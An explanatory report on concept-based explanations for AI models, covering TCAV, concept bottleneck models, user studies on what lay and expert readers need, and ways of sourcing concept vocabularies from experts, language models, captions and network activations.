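# Choosing simple concepts for AI explanations that non-experts can understand

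## Concept-based explanations and where people enter them

A concept-based explanation describes what an AI model did in terms of attributes that a person can recognise in the input, such as "striped chest" in a photograph of a bird, "time pressure" in an email or "bone spur" in an x-ray. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, the branch of AI research that tries to make models' outputs understandable to the people who build the models, use them or are affected by the results. Neural networks, the models behind most image and language systems, are difficult to explain in this way. A neural network turns its input into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a score for each possible answer. The difficulty is that the intermediate numbers, called activations, may not correspond to any word a person would use.

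There are two main ways to get from those numbers to words. A researcher can measure how a trained network's answers respond to a concept, or a developer can build a new model that first scores named concepts and then bases its answer only on those scores. Either way, people have to choose the words and supply examples of what they mean.

### One prediction, explained twice

A model that distinguishes between two North American sparrows, Le Conte's and Savannah, labels a photograph of a small brown bird "Le Conte's". The user wants to know why.

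One possible reply is a saliency map, a heatmap over the photograph that is brightest where a small change in the pixels would change the model's score the most. If the chest is brightest, the user knows where the evidence is but not whether it is the chest's colour or its stripes, because both occupy the same pixels. In their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) regard this as a basic problem with explanations at the level of input features. In their view, more robust heatmaps would not solve it, because non-experts in particular may still find no meaning in them.

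The other reply is a list, such as "striped chest, not detected; warm-coloured chest, not detected; white throat, detected". Anyone looking at the photograph can check each item and disagree with it. If the chest is plainly striped, the user has found a mistake without knowing anything about neural networks or much about sparrows.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people can't reliably tell from heatmaps what a network depends on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was right. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each one depended on the picture or the caption. When 50 crowd workers saw saliency heatmaps from these networks, they correctly identified which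 of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. But the workers weren't shown a concept-based explanation of the same networks, so the result is stronger evidence against two heatmap methods of that period than in favour of concepts.

### Concepts, base concepts and concept sets

In this report, a concept is an attribute with a name or a set of examples that a person can judge present or absent in an input. The literature also uses the word more loosely, and Poeta and colleagues count four kinds: attributes that people define, clusters of similar samples that an algorithm finds without labels, prototypes (training examples, or parts of them, that each stand for many others), and pieces of a textual description of a class. Clusters don't come with names, so a person has to look at each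 one and decide what to call it, if anything.

A base concept is one of the elementary concepts that make up an explanation, and it is not explained further. "Striped chest" is a base concept if the explanation stops there. It could be broken down into dark lines on a pale ground, and then into edges and contrasts, but the explanation can stop earlier because the reader already knows what a striped chest is. The concept set is all the base concepts that an explanation may use for a given task.

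Papers use the term "base concept" differently. In *V2C-CBM* (2025), a "base concept vocabulary" is a set of common words and short phrases made from them. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) uses "base concept" more narrowly, for the parts of a composed concept, such as "red" and "sphere" in "red sphere". Most authors write "concept set" or "vocabulary" instead, and the sizes vary widely. A model that tells two sparrows apart can need only six concepts, while *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) has a vocabulary of 1,500 before further pruning.

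Concepts that are sound on their own can also fail when composed. Stein and colleagues studied how CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, represents birds of different colours and sizes. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, recovered directions in the model's activations for "white birds" and "small birds", but adding the two directions did not give "small white birds". When they predicted combined concepts from their parts on a set of bird photographs, averages over labelled examples reached a mean average precision of 0.81 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.66 for the directions from principal component analysis.

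### Testing a trained network for a concept

Kim and colleagues called their method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. It leaves the network as it is. Their stock example is whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. An analyst collects pictures that show the concept (striped things of any sort) and a batch of random pictures. For some concepts 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
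2. The analyst runs both groups through the network and records the activations at one layer. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron in that layer.
3. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The vector at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector, v.
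4. For each zebra photograph x, the analyst computes how the network's zebra score changes if the activations move a tiny step along v. In symbols this is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v, where a(x) stands for the activations and h for the part of the network that turns them into the zebra score.
5. The TCAV score is the number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0, divided by the number of zebra photographs.

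If the zebra score rises along the stripe direction for 90 out of 100 photographs (invented numbers), the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score counts a tiny rise the same as a large one, so 0.9 does not mean that stripes supply 90% of the evidence, although it is easy to misread it that way. The score also describes a whole class, so it does not by itself explain the network's answer for a particular photograph.

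Step 3 will produce a vector from any two groups of pictures, even meaningless ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This significance test ruled out "dotted" in one layer of a well-known image network, where the concept had scored high for zebras.

The method is attractive because the analyst can choose a concept that the network's developers never thought of. The networks in the 2017 experiments had no labels for colour or gender, yet "red" proved important for fire engines and "female" for aprons. The weakness is that the network may not represent the concept in a form that a flat boundary can separate. Poeta and colleagues point out that after-the-fact methods in general cannot guarantee that a model has learned the concept or uses it.

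### Building the concepts into the model

A concept bottleneck model removes the doubt about whether a model uses the concepts, because it computes its answer only from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this old idea its present form. A concept detector g takes the input x and produces one score per concept. A label predictor f then computes the answer from those scores alone, so that y = f(g(x)). In one of the paper's two applications, g scored ten clinical concepts in knee x-rays, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f used the scores to grade arthritis. In the other, g scored 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and f used the scores to identify the bird as one of 200 species.

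Training requires examples that carry both the right answer and the right concept labels, and there are three ways to go about it. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from the pictures, while f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two meet only when the model is in use, and f then has to cope with detection errors that it never met in training. In sequential training, g comes first and f learns from g's actual output, so it can adapt to the detector's habitual mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

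error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts,

where the developer picks λ. A very large λ brings the result close to sequential training. As λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network whose "concept scores" owe nothing to the concepts. In between, joint training can improve the answers by letting a score carry more than the presence of the named concept, which the literature calls leakage.

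How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. On the birds, Koh and colleagues measured error rates of 17.5% for a standard network, 19.9% for the joint model and about 24% for independent and sequential training. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard one. In 2025, Poeta and colleagues still listed lost accuracy as a limitation of the basic design, and said it was worse with few concepts and a simple label predictor. That is the combination that suits a lay reader. Later designs avoid most of the loss by representing each concept with a group of numbers instead of one score, but a person can no longer interpret those numbers individually.

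Concept labels do help a model identify concepts more accurately. Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the bird attributes from a standard network with linear classifiers, much as TCAV does, and got about 9% of them wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. They concluded that developers who know in advance which concepts practitioners use do better to train on those concepts than to hope to find them afterwards.

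The labels are expensive, however. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a task with m concepts multiplies the annotation cost by m. As a result, few suitable datasets exist. Of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020, 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, for which correcting a concept has no clear practical importance. The design has also spread beyond images. The paper describes "typed decision models", in which a language model answers a fixed list of questions (the concepts) about an input, and a rule (the label predictor) turns the answers into a decision, such as whether a software agent may take its next action.

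### The sparrow model in numbers

The two sparrows come from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), for which the researchers built a small bottleneck model to test whether it helps lay people decide. Its six concepts are warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides, crested head, white throat and striped chest. For each concept, a separate classifier takes the output of a fixed image network and predicts whether the concept is present. The label predictor is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and uses a fixed curve to convert it into a probability. The researchers trained the classifiers and the label predictor independently, and the model classified 81.4% of its test photographs correctly.

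Two of the six concepts are enough to follow the arithmetic. The weights here are invented for illustration and are not those of the real model:

score for "Savannah" = −1 + 2 × (striped chest) − 1.5 × (warm-coloured chest)

Each concept counts as 1 if the detector finds it and 0 if it doesn't. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. A bird with a warm-coloured chest and no stripes scores −2.5, which gives a probability of 0.08 for Savannah and 0.92 for Le Conte's.

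Suppose the photograph shows a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest, but the concept detector misses the stripes and detects no warm colour either. The score is −1, the probability of Savannah is 0.27, and the model predicts "Le Conte's". Bogani and colleagues illustrate their own model with the same kind of error, a missed striped chest.

The sum shows that the mistake lies in one detector, since the label predictor correctly applied its weights to the scores it received. A person who can see the stripes can switch that score on and have the label predictor recompute the answer. The sum also includes the −1, which a list of concepts would hide. When nothing is detected, the whole answer comes from this built-in lean towards Le Conte's, which corresponds to no attribute of the bird. A user who sees two grey "not detected" boxes and a confident label may reasonably wonder what the label is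 based on.

Weighted sums are popular for this purpose because people can follow them. *UFO* (2023) uses a linear label predictor for this reason, and adds that people reason more easily with "present" or "absent" than with a probability of 0.74. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) showed study participants explanations that were weighted sums of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts.

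### Who enters, and where

Three groups of people with different knowledge deal with these models. Developers build and train the model. Domain experts, such as radiologists or experienced birders, know the subject but may know nothing about machine learning. Lay users have no training in the subject or in machine learning, but they use the model or are affected by it. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) draws on a similar division and recommends concept-based explanations partly because readers don't need technical knowledge of how networks learn. But a reader given the concept "bone spur" still needs to know what one looks like on an x-ray.

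People enter at five points:

- They propose concepts. For the knee x-rays, the standard grading practice of radiologists supplied them. Where no such standard exists, Koh and colleagues point to earlier work in which crowd workers named what distinguished one example from another. Some systems leave the list to the user, and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) warns that users will overlook some of the concepts they need and be unaware of others.
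- They label examples, either by marking concepts as present or absent in the training data of a bottleneck model or by collecting the pictures that define a concept for TCAV.
- They vet the set, for instance by striking out a concept that merely repeats the name of the answer. "Savannah-like plumage" would make a very accurate concept and a useless explanation.
- They correct scores while the model is in use, as with the missed stripes.
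- They make the decision. The model may say "Le Conte's" with a probability of 0.73, and it is still the person who writes a species in the notebook.

A developer or an expert may be involved at any of these points. A lay user is often involved only in the last two, after other people have chosen the words. How much that matters depends on which words they chose. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) leaves open, among other questions, what makes a concept understandable to people.

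Where people can intervene also depends on how the explanation is built. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and showed the results to a doctor. For the mild grade, the network's score responded strongly to a kind of aneurysm that is diagnostic of a higher grade, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor said she would like to reduce the weight of that concept. She could see the problem with TCAV's help but had no concept score to change, and a patient looking at the same chart could not have known that anything was wrong.

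## Why explanations use concepts that lay people already know

A patient who can't recognise an aneurysm in a photograph of her own retina has to take that concept on trust, along with the grade. The usual case for everyday concepts starts from this problem and runs in three steps:

1. An explanation helps only if its reader can check it against the input.
2. To check it, the reader has to recognise each concept without help.
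3. Many people who make decisions with a model, or whom those decisions affect, have no training in machine learning or in the task's domain.

So the base concepts should be ones that these people already know.

Readers can check whether a concept is really in the image, as with the sparrow's missed stripes, and whether it should affect the network's answer at all. *ConceptExplainer* gives the example of a network that mistakes Samoyeds, a breed of white dog, for wolves because of the snow behind them. A reader who knows what snow is can see that the network is relying on the wrong thing, even without knowing how to tell a Samoyed from a wolf.

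The first step is too broad. Someone may want an explanation to learn the task or to take a better photograph next time, and neither requires catching the model's mistakes. The argument works best for explanations meant to help a reader decide whether to accept an answer. The second step assumes that the reader's vocabulary is fixed, although people can learn new concepts (discussed in a later section). The third is a claim about who the readers are, and it is only partly true.

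### Who reads explanations, and what they need from the words

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) drew on five projects in which they had introduced models to people at work. The models mostly used tables of data, not pictures. A feature is a column in the table, such as a child's age, and a typical explanation lists the features that pushed the model's score up or down. Features therefore have the same role in these explanations as base concepts have in others, though they warn that images and text need separate discussion.

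The paper distinguishes five types of user: developers, theorists who study how models work in general, ethicists who examine fairness and accountability, decision makers who use a model's output in their work, and impacted users who are affected by the results. Decision makers mostly lack machine-learning expertise, but in these projects they knew their own field well. Impacted users rarely know machine learning and often don't know the field either. The argument's third step is therefore right that both groups generally lack machine-learning expertise, but its claim that users lack domain knowledge mainly fits impacted users.

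Zytek and colleagues then separate ten properties that people tend to lump together as "interpretable". Their running example is a model that predicts a car's maximum speed.

| Property | What it requires | A car feature without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The reader knows the words or codes | "x12" |
| Human-worded | The phrasing is the one most natural to the reader | "Color is blue: TRUE" |
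| Understandable | It refers to a real-world quantity that the reader can reason about | Normalised horsepower |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to believe that it bears on the answer | Colour |
| Abstract concept | It combines several measurements into an idea in the reader's language | Horsepower, a single measurement |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data | An overall "quality" rating |
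| Simulatable | The reader could recompute it from the raw data | "Yearly miles travelled", which could be an average or a trend |
| Predictive | It correlates with the answer | Colour |
| Model-compatible | The model can process it without an error | Colour, as a word |
| Model-ready | It has the exact form that the developers used in training | Horsepower in its original units |

Changes that make data more useful to a model can make it harder for people to understand. Many models work better when developers rescale their inputs, so a horsepower of 150 might go in as 0.4, a number no driver can reason about. Zytek and colleagues want developers to reverse such changes before they show anyone an explanation. They complain that standard software makes it easy to convert the inputs but offers little help with converting them back.

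The literature had mostly covered only the top row or two of the table. The team reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, and only 30 defined the term or gave any way to measure it. Seven of those 30 treated a feature as interpretable if a person had chosen or built it, or if it resembled one that a person would choose. Only one paper had measured interpretability with users.

### Plain words that still confuse

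The child welfare project shows a problem with that definition. A model gave social workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse. The model was a linear regression, about as simple as models get, with more than 400 features written by hand in ordinary English. When the team showed the social workers how much each feature had contributed to the score, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the model or the type of explanation.

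One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Although all of those words are familiar, screeners preferred a plain negative statement, such as "the child has no siblings". Wording like the original usually appears because a regression accepts only numbers, so software splits a category into yes/no columns. Screeners also often used age groups like "infant" and "toddler", which follow a child's development, whereas a developer might have divided the ages into equal bands.

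Other features were clear but still caused problems. Screeners couldn't see why a family's food aid had anything to do with risk. One expert saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered the score considerably, and couldn't understand how that protected a child. Rewording the feature would not help, because the expert already understood it. Zytek and colleagues count this as a failure of meaningfulness. But the explanation was also useful, because it let a person with no knowledge of regression spot that the model may have picked up an accident of record-keeping.

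In the cybersecurity project, analysts found raw logs more useful than features that were easy to put into words. Some malicious programs use an algorithm to generate a long list of web domains, then try each in turn to contact their operator. The operator runs the same algorithm, so he knows the list and needs to register only one domain on it. The model flagged infected machines from summary features such as the number of failed domain lookups and how random the names looked, but the analysts got more from the relevant log lines, which showed the particular domains a machine had tried to reach. Heart surgeons and other clinicians likewise found the original pulse signal more useful than "mean heart rate". In online education, by contrast, the most useful features were broad ideas such as "participation", which combined hours of video watched with homework attempts.

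The paper reports practical lessons from the people who built the tools, and doesn't measure how much any single rewording helped. Nearly all the users were experts in their domain. The cases are therefore good evidence that plain wording doesn't always lead to understanding and that the right words depend on the reader's work, but weaker evidence of how a lay reader would understand the same screens.

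### Why people say "bird"

A plain word can still be too general or too specific. A sparrow is also a bird and an animal, and most people who see one call it a bird. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, called this preferred level the basic level. They explained it as a compromise between narrow categories, which let the hearer predict many properties, and broad ones, which save effort by ignoring differences that don't matter at the moment. The basic level is the broadest one at which members of a category still have a lot in common.

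The paper makes this more exact with a quantity called cue validity. The cue validity of an attribute x for a category y is the probability that a thing belongs to y, given that it has x. For a whole category, Rosch and colleagues add this up over the category's attributes:

V(y) = Σ P(y | x), for all attributes x of y.

The total isn't a probability and can exceed 1. The attribute "has a seat", for example, points strongly to "chair" but only weakly to "kitchen chair", because every other kind of chair has a seat too. It adds nothing to "furniture", because lamps and tables have no seat, so the attribute isn't common to the category. The total is therefore largest at the middle level, "chair".

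To test this, Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 objects at three levels. They kept an attribute if at least six of the 20 students who saw a word had listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. "Furniture" ended up with no shared attributes, while "chair", "table" and "lamp" averaged seven and narrower names such as "kitchen chair" averaged 7.8. In their other experiments, people mostly used basic-level names when naming a rapid series of pictures, and were quickest to confirm that a picture matched a name at this level.

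The students gave "bird" 14 attributes, and names like "sparrow" added only two more. This surprised Rosch and colleagues, who had expected "sparrow" and "trout" to be basic from anthropologists' work on plant names. They wondered whether a fish specialist would have answered differently, but left the question open.

In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested 12 bird experts and 12 dog experts, with each group serving as novices in the other's field. Bird experts used specific names such as "robin" for 74% of the bird pictures, while dog experts used specific names for 40% of the dog pictures. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that this is because quick identification is central to birdwatching, while dog experts mostly train, groom or breed one or two breeds. Outside their own field, both groups used the basic name, such as "dog", 76% of the time, even though the analysis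 excluded pictures whose specific names they didn't know. People therefore don't always use the specific names they know. In their overview *The Expertise of Perception*, Tanaka and Philibert (2022) still treat the shift toward specific names as characteristic of perceptual experts.

Basic-level names are the easiest for a lay reader, but they don't help distinguish one sparrow from another, since both are birds with wings and beaks. Tanaka and Taylor's attribute lists suggest that describing the parts can help. When participants listed the parts of a bird or dog in general, only 14% of the parts came with a description, compared with 78% for particular species and breeds, as in "red breast" or "floppy ears". Anyone can find the part and judge the quality in such a phrase, which is probably why a lay reader can check "striped chest" too.

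There is some evidence that AI models also tend to name things with basic-level words. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested two small vision-language models, which take a picture and a written request and answer in text. They gave each model 50 pictures from each of 565 everyday categories and asked it to describe the main subject in as few words as possible. The basic-level word appeared in 60% of the answers from Llama 3.2 Vision and 52% of those from Molmo. When they told the models to answer as an expert on the subject, the rates fell to 54% and 49%.

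The evidence only weakly supports Sawyer and colleagues' conclusion that the models acquired a human preference, together with the expert's shift away from it. Their 50% threshold for a preference comes from their own reading of the psychological literature, and Molmo barely passed it. They searched the answers for a matching word and did not sort the rest into broader names, narrower names and mistakes, so the drop under the expert prompt may not be a move towards specific names. The expert prompt also made the models use part of a 30-token limit (a token is a word or piece of a word) to introduce themselves, leaving less room for the answer. The question matters because developers now often ask such models to propose concepts, and a model that names things as most people do would be more likely to suggest words that lay readers know.

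### What users of a bird app wanted

The same divide between beginners and experts appeared when researchers asked people directly what kind of explanation they wanted. For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. (This is a different Kim from the one behind TCAV.) Seven were beginners, six had been birding for a few years or knew most local species, and seven were experts. Their knowledge of AI ranged from none to daily professional use.

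Each participant saw three real identifications by the app. One was correct, one was a mistake that experienced birders would also make, and one was a mistake that people wouldn't make. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they made up four explanations for each identification:

- a heatmap over the photograph
- similar photographs from the training data
- a list of named concepts with numerical weights
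- prototypes, with boxes around parts of the user's photograph and matching parts from other photographs

Fourteen of the 20 participants named prototypes as a favourite. Many found the heatmaps too coarse, and participants often remarked that they just highlighted the bird. Participants also liked the concept lists, mainly because they broke the answer into the parts that birders look for. One expert said that this was how people learned to identify birds before the technology existed. Two participants described the kind of checking that the argument for everyday concepts depends on. One would not believe an identification based on red feathers if the bird had none, and the other would become more sceptical if the list included a long beak that the bird didn't have.

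Four participants, all intermediate or expert birders, found concepts such as "long beak" and "white body" too general and asked for birders' terms like "rump", "wingbars" and "cap". None of the seven beginners did. Several participants, including some beginners, had trouble with the numbers. One who worked with AI asked whether 1.7 was good, and a beginner reported tuning out after a while. The number of concepts also matters, but it is a separate choice.

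Participants also wanted explanations for purposes other than catching errors. Seven wanted help deciding when to trust the app, and 14 wanted to become better at identifying birds themselves. Four hoped to learn how to give the app better photographs or recordings, and three, all with a strong AI background, wanted to send corrections to the developers. The desire to learn is a problem for the argument that explanations should use familiar concepts so that people can check them, because someone who wants to become a birder needs to find out what a wingbar is and won't learn it from explanations that avoid the word.

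### What familiar words cost

Experts lose precision when everyday terms replace their own. A wingbar can help separate two species that otherwise look alike, while "white body" describes many birds. The bird experts in Tanaka and Taylor's study also listed more behaviour than novices did for particular species, such as where a bird lives and how it feeds. A list of things visible in one photograph leaves out most of that information, even in expert terms.

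Part of the loss is avoidable. Kim and colleagues propose a design for Merlin in which the user first sees boxes on the photograph and can tap one for a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". A beginner can check this description, which is close to what a birder means by a wingbar. Users who want numbers could see those too. Zytek and colleagues similarly suggest adjusting the level of detail to the reader, for example by showing either a plot's exact soil type or the broader geological zone it belongs to. Both approaches require extra work from the developer, and some expert terms have no short equivalent.

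Simple concepts can also hide information from lay readers, who are less likely to notice. Zytek and colleagues warn that an explanation may be less faithful to the model if it uses any terms other than the model's own inputs. Their example is a model that predicts whether a person will reoffend and gives Black people a higher risk. If a developer folded race into a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", the explanation would be easier to read but would hide the most important thing about the model. Restricting the model itself to features that people find meaningful has a different drawback, because the model could then never discover a pattern that nobody expected.

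The Merlin interviews are evidence of what people like. Nobody in the study used a working explanation, and the researchers didn't measure whether any of the four forms helped people spot a wrong identification. Separate experiments are needed to test how concept explanations affect decisions. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would leave learners with false knowledge, and another that it would encourage people to "double down" on the mistake. People may find an explanation easier to believe just because it sounds like an experienced birder.

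Even when a concept list uses familiar words, users can't tell from it whether the app recognised the concepts first and then the bird, as a concept bottleneck model does, or whether a separate program produced the list afterwards. Two participants who knew something about AI asked which it would be.

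## Where candidate concepts come from

The researchers in the Merlin study wrote the app's concept lists themselves. Developers of a working model can also ask people who know the subject, ask a language model, or search a trained network for patterns it already responds to. Lists written by people cost the most, but the people who write them understand the words. Patterns found in a network require no list, but somebody has to check whether a person can tell what they are.

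### Lists that people write

The most widely used list of concepts comes from CUB, a collection of bird photographs used in most papers on concept bottleneck models. The list has 312 attributes, each either present or absent. Researchers commonly use 112 of them, in 28 groups. Many are phrases like "striped chest", which a lay reader can check. But somebody had to label thousands of photographs, and the result is useful only for birds.

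In *SkinCon*, Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) made a comparable list for skin disease. Two dermatologists, with five and six years of clinical experience, wrote down terms for the most common shapes, sizes, colours and textures of skin lesions before looking at the images. They worked from a standard textbook and the vocabulary dermatologists use with one another, and both had to approve every term. One dermatologist then marked which of the resulting 48 concepts were present in each of 3,230 photographs.

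This is expert vocabulary, although some of the words look ordinary. Lay readers will notice that they don't know "telangiectasia" (small, widened blood vessels that show in the skin), but they may not realize that "plaque" also has a technical meaning. A dermatologist uses it for a raised area more than 1 cm across but less than 1 cm high, and calls the lesion a "nodule" if it is 1 cm high or more. A patient would need these definitions, although the dermatologist who did the labelling did not.

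The list also contains plain words such as "black", "purple" and "scar", which can also cause problems. In a model that Daneshjou and colleagues built from these concepts, "scar" counted as evidence that a lesion was benign, but they point out that skin cancer can return near the scar from an earlier removal.

For their experiments they used only 22 of the 48 concepts, because they wanted at least 50 photographs of each to train a detector. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) keeps 22 for the same reason. The cut-off favours concepts that are common in this collection, which may not be the ones that matter most for a diagnosis or that a patient would recognise. The examples are also unevenly spread across skin tones. Removing near-duplicates left 2,217 labelled photographs, of which 1,176 showed light skin and 242 showed dark skin. A concept can therefore have many examples overall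 but very few on dark skin.

Daneshjou and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. A second dermatologist reviewed 323 photographs and agreed with 97.6% of the marks, but could see the marks while judging them. Two other dermatologists labelled 956 photographs from scratch and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. If that figure counts all 48 boxes for each photograph, a person who ticked nothing would have done almost as well, agreeing on about 93% of the boxes, because the reviewed photographs had just over three marks each.

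Researchers reuse such lists because they are expensive to make. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) maps several other skin datasets to SkinCon's 48 concepts, using a language model to convert clinicians' free text. The combined dataset is five times larger than SkinCon but still uses the vocabulary that two dermatologists chose.

### Lists from language models

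A language model can suggest concepts without anyone labelling an image. Label-free concept bottleneck models, a design from 2023, made use of this. In outline, the procedure is as follows:

1. The developer gives a language model the names of the classes, such as 200 bird species, and asks for attributes that would help to recognise each one.
2. Numerical filters remove unsuitable suggestions.
3. An image-and-text model such as CLIP scores how well each remaining phrase matches each photograph. These scores replace the concept labels that people would otherwise have to supply.
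4. A label predictor learns to compute the answer from the scores.

The main weakness is in the first step. The language model works from the species' name, not the photographs, so it can return any fact associated with that name. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) compared the concepts that several systems produced for the same bird photographs. The concepts from *Language in a Bottle*, another 2023 design that starts from a language model's suggestions, included where a species breeds. A later system added what it eats and which birds it is related to. These statements may be true and use familiar words, but nobody can check them against the photograph. The label-free lists had a different fault, with several phrases describing much the same cue. Cagliyan and colleagues took their examples from the rival systems' own papers, which is fair, but a handful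 can't show how common each fault is.

One remedy is to test the suggestions against the images. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, start from the label-free procedure and pass its suggestions to a segmentation model, which outlines the part of a picture that matches a phrase. For each concept k and class c they compute

occurrence rate = (photographs of c in which the model outlines k) / (all photographs of c).

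If the model outlines a yellow beak in 80 of 100 photographs of a species (invented numbers), the rate is 0.8. Elisha and colleagues keep only concepts that occur often enough and whose outlined regions overlap well with the bird or object itself, which helps exclude background concepts. "Breeds in the far north" should fail because there is nothing to outline. The filter depends on the segmentation model, though, and may discard attributes that anyone could judge but that have no outline of their own, such as a bird's overall size.

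Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, tested whether people prefer a language model's concepts to the alternatives. They used 45 pairs of image sets, with eight pictures of one kind of scene in each set. For every pair, they obtained three lists of seven concepts that were meant to describe what the first set had and the second lacked:

- For the human list, three raters looked at the pictures. The researchers took the concepts that all three had mentioned, then those that two had mentioned, and filled any remaining places at random.
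- GPT-4 received only the tags of objects in the pictures, such as "shopping carts" and "weighing machine".
- ECII, an older program based on formal logic, matched the same tags to Wikipedia's hierarchy of categories and looked for categories that fitted the first set but not the second.

For a set of supermarket pictures, the human list included "aisle", "produce" and "shelf", while GPT-4's included "retail store", "cash register" and "produce section". Crowd workers saw two lists at a time and chose the one that better described the difference. Barua and colleagues recruited 300 workers and analysed the answers of 265, after excluding those who failed more than one attention check. (Their reported passes and failures add up to 310, so the count contains a mistake.) Workers preferred the human list to ECII's in 83% of comparisons and to GPT-4's in 69%. They preferred GPT-4's list to ECII's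 in 63%.

GPT-4 did better than the logic program even though both started from the same tags. Its loss to the human raters is harder to interpret, because only the raters had seen the pictures. The workers also judged how well a list described the pictures, not how well it explained a model's answer. The result is from 2024, and developers have since begun to let the model that supplies the words look at the images.

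### Free text in place of a list

Cagliyan and colleagues do this in their own system, which has no concept list when training begins. It works in five steps:

1. An image-and-text model writes several captions for each photograph, usually five. The prompt asks for attributes such as colour, shape and texture, and discourages the model from naming the species.
2. A program replaces any class name that slips through, or any broader group name, with a neutral phrase such as "the object". Otherwise the caption could simply contain the answer.
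3. A text classifier learns to predict the class from the captions alone. For a new photograph, it averages its scores over the captions.
4. The researchers then look for the phrases that mattered. They remove a phrase from a caption and measure how far the score for the correct class falls. A phrase that lowers the score from 5 to 3 when it disappears has an importance of 2, and one that raises the score has an importance of 0.
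5. They group similar phrases within each class and use the most typical phrase in each group as the name of a concept.

The phrases describe actual photographs, so most of them refer to something visible. GPT-3.5 rated 92% of the bird concepts as fitting their species, compared with 86% for a list that a language model had written in advance. No people rated the phrases. When Cagliyan and colleagues replaced the other system's list with their own, accuracy on the birds rose only from 75.8% to 76.3%. The new list is therefore useful mainly because readers can check its concepts.

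A person can correct this model by editing the caption. Cagliyan and colleagues took photographs from the 20 bird species that the model got wrong most often and added the most important concept for the correct species to each caption. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. The phrases clearly affect the classifier, but the researchers chose each one using the right answer, so a user who doesn't know the species shouldn't expect the same gain.

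The classifier works from the caption rather than the photograph, so no later step can correct a detail that the caption omits or gets wrong. This may be why the system reached only 84.2% on a collection of flowers, while a label-free model reached 94.4%, although the two used different image models. On birds, the system did better, reaching 76.9% against the label-free model's 58.6%. The method also cannot explain a network that is already in use, because it replaces that network.

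### Concepts found inside a network

An existing network may depend on patterns that no expert or language model would list. A method called ACE, introduced in 2019, looks for such patterns automatically. It cuts the pictures of a class into segments, resizes each one, fills the space around it with a plain colour and runs it through the network. Segments that produce similar activations form a cluster, and each cluster is a candidate concept that the analyst can then test with TCAV. ACE outputs only the picture segments, so a person has to identify what those in a cluster have in common, for example that they all show wheels.

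A car's wheel, enlarged and surrounded by grey, looks unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's activations may partly reflect the grey. ACE also discards clusters that look unhelpful without measuring how much of the network's behaviour this leaves unexplained.

Multi-dimensional concept discovery, from 2023, deals with both problems. It runs whole pictures through the network and clusters the activations at each location. It then describes each cluster by several directions in the activation space, where a concept activation vector would use only one. Suppose h is the network's last layer of activations for a picture, and the score for a class is w · h. The method divides h into one part for each concept and a remainder, so that

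w · h = w · h₁ + w · h₂ + … + w · hₘ + w · h_rest.

Each term on the right except the last is one concept's contribution to the score. The last term is the remainder, which is whatever the concepts miss, so the sum is always exact. The concepts are close to complete when the remainder is small, because they then account for nearly all of the score.

An exact sum is of little use to readers who can't tell what its terms stand for. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) found that the heatmaps from multi-dimensional concept discovery were blocky and often didn't follow the edges of objects. Their revised method divides the pictures with Segment Anything, a segmentation model trained on outlines drawn by people. To avoid the grey filler, it makes the network ignore everything outside the segment at almost every layer. For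 photographs in the class "tailed frog", one of the concepts it found was human hands. A lay reader could spot this mistake as easily as the snow behind the Samoyeds.

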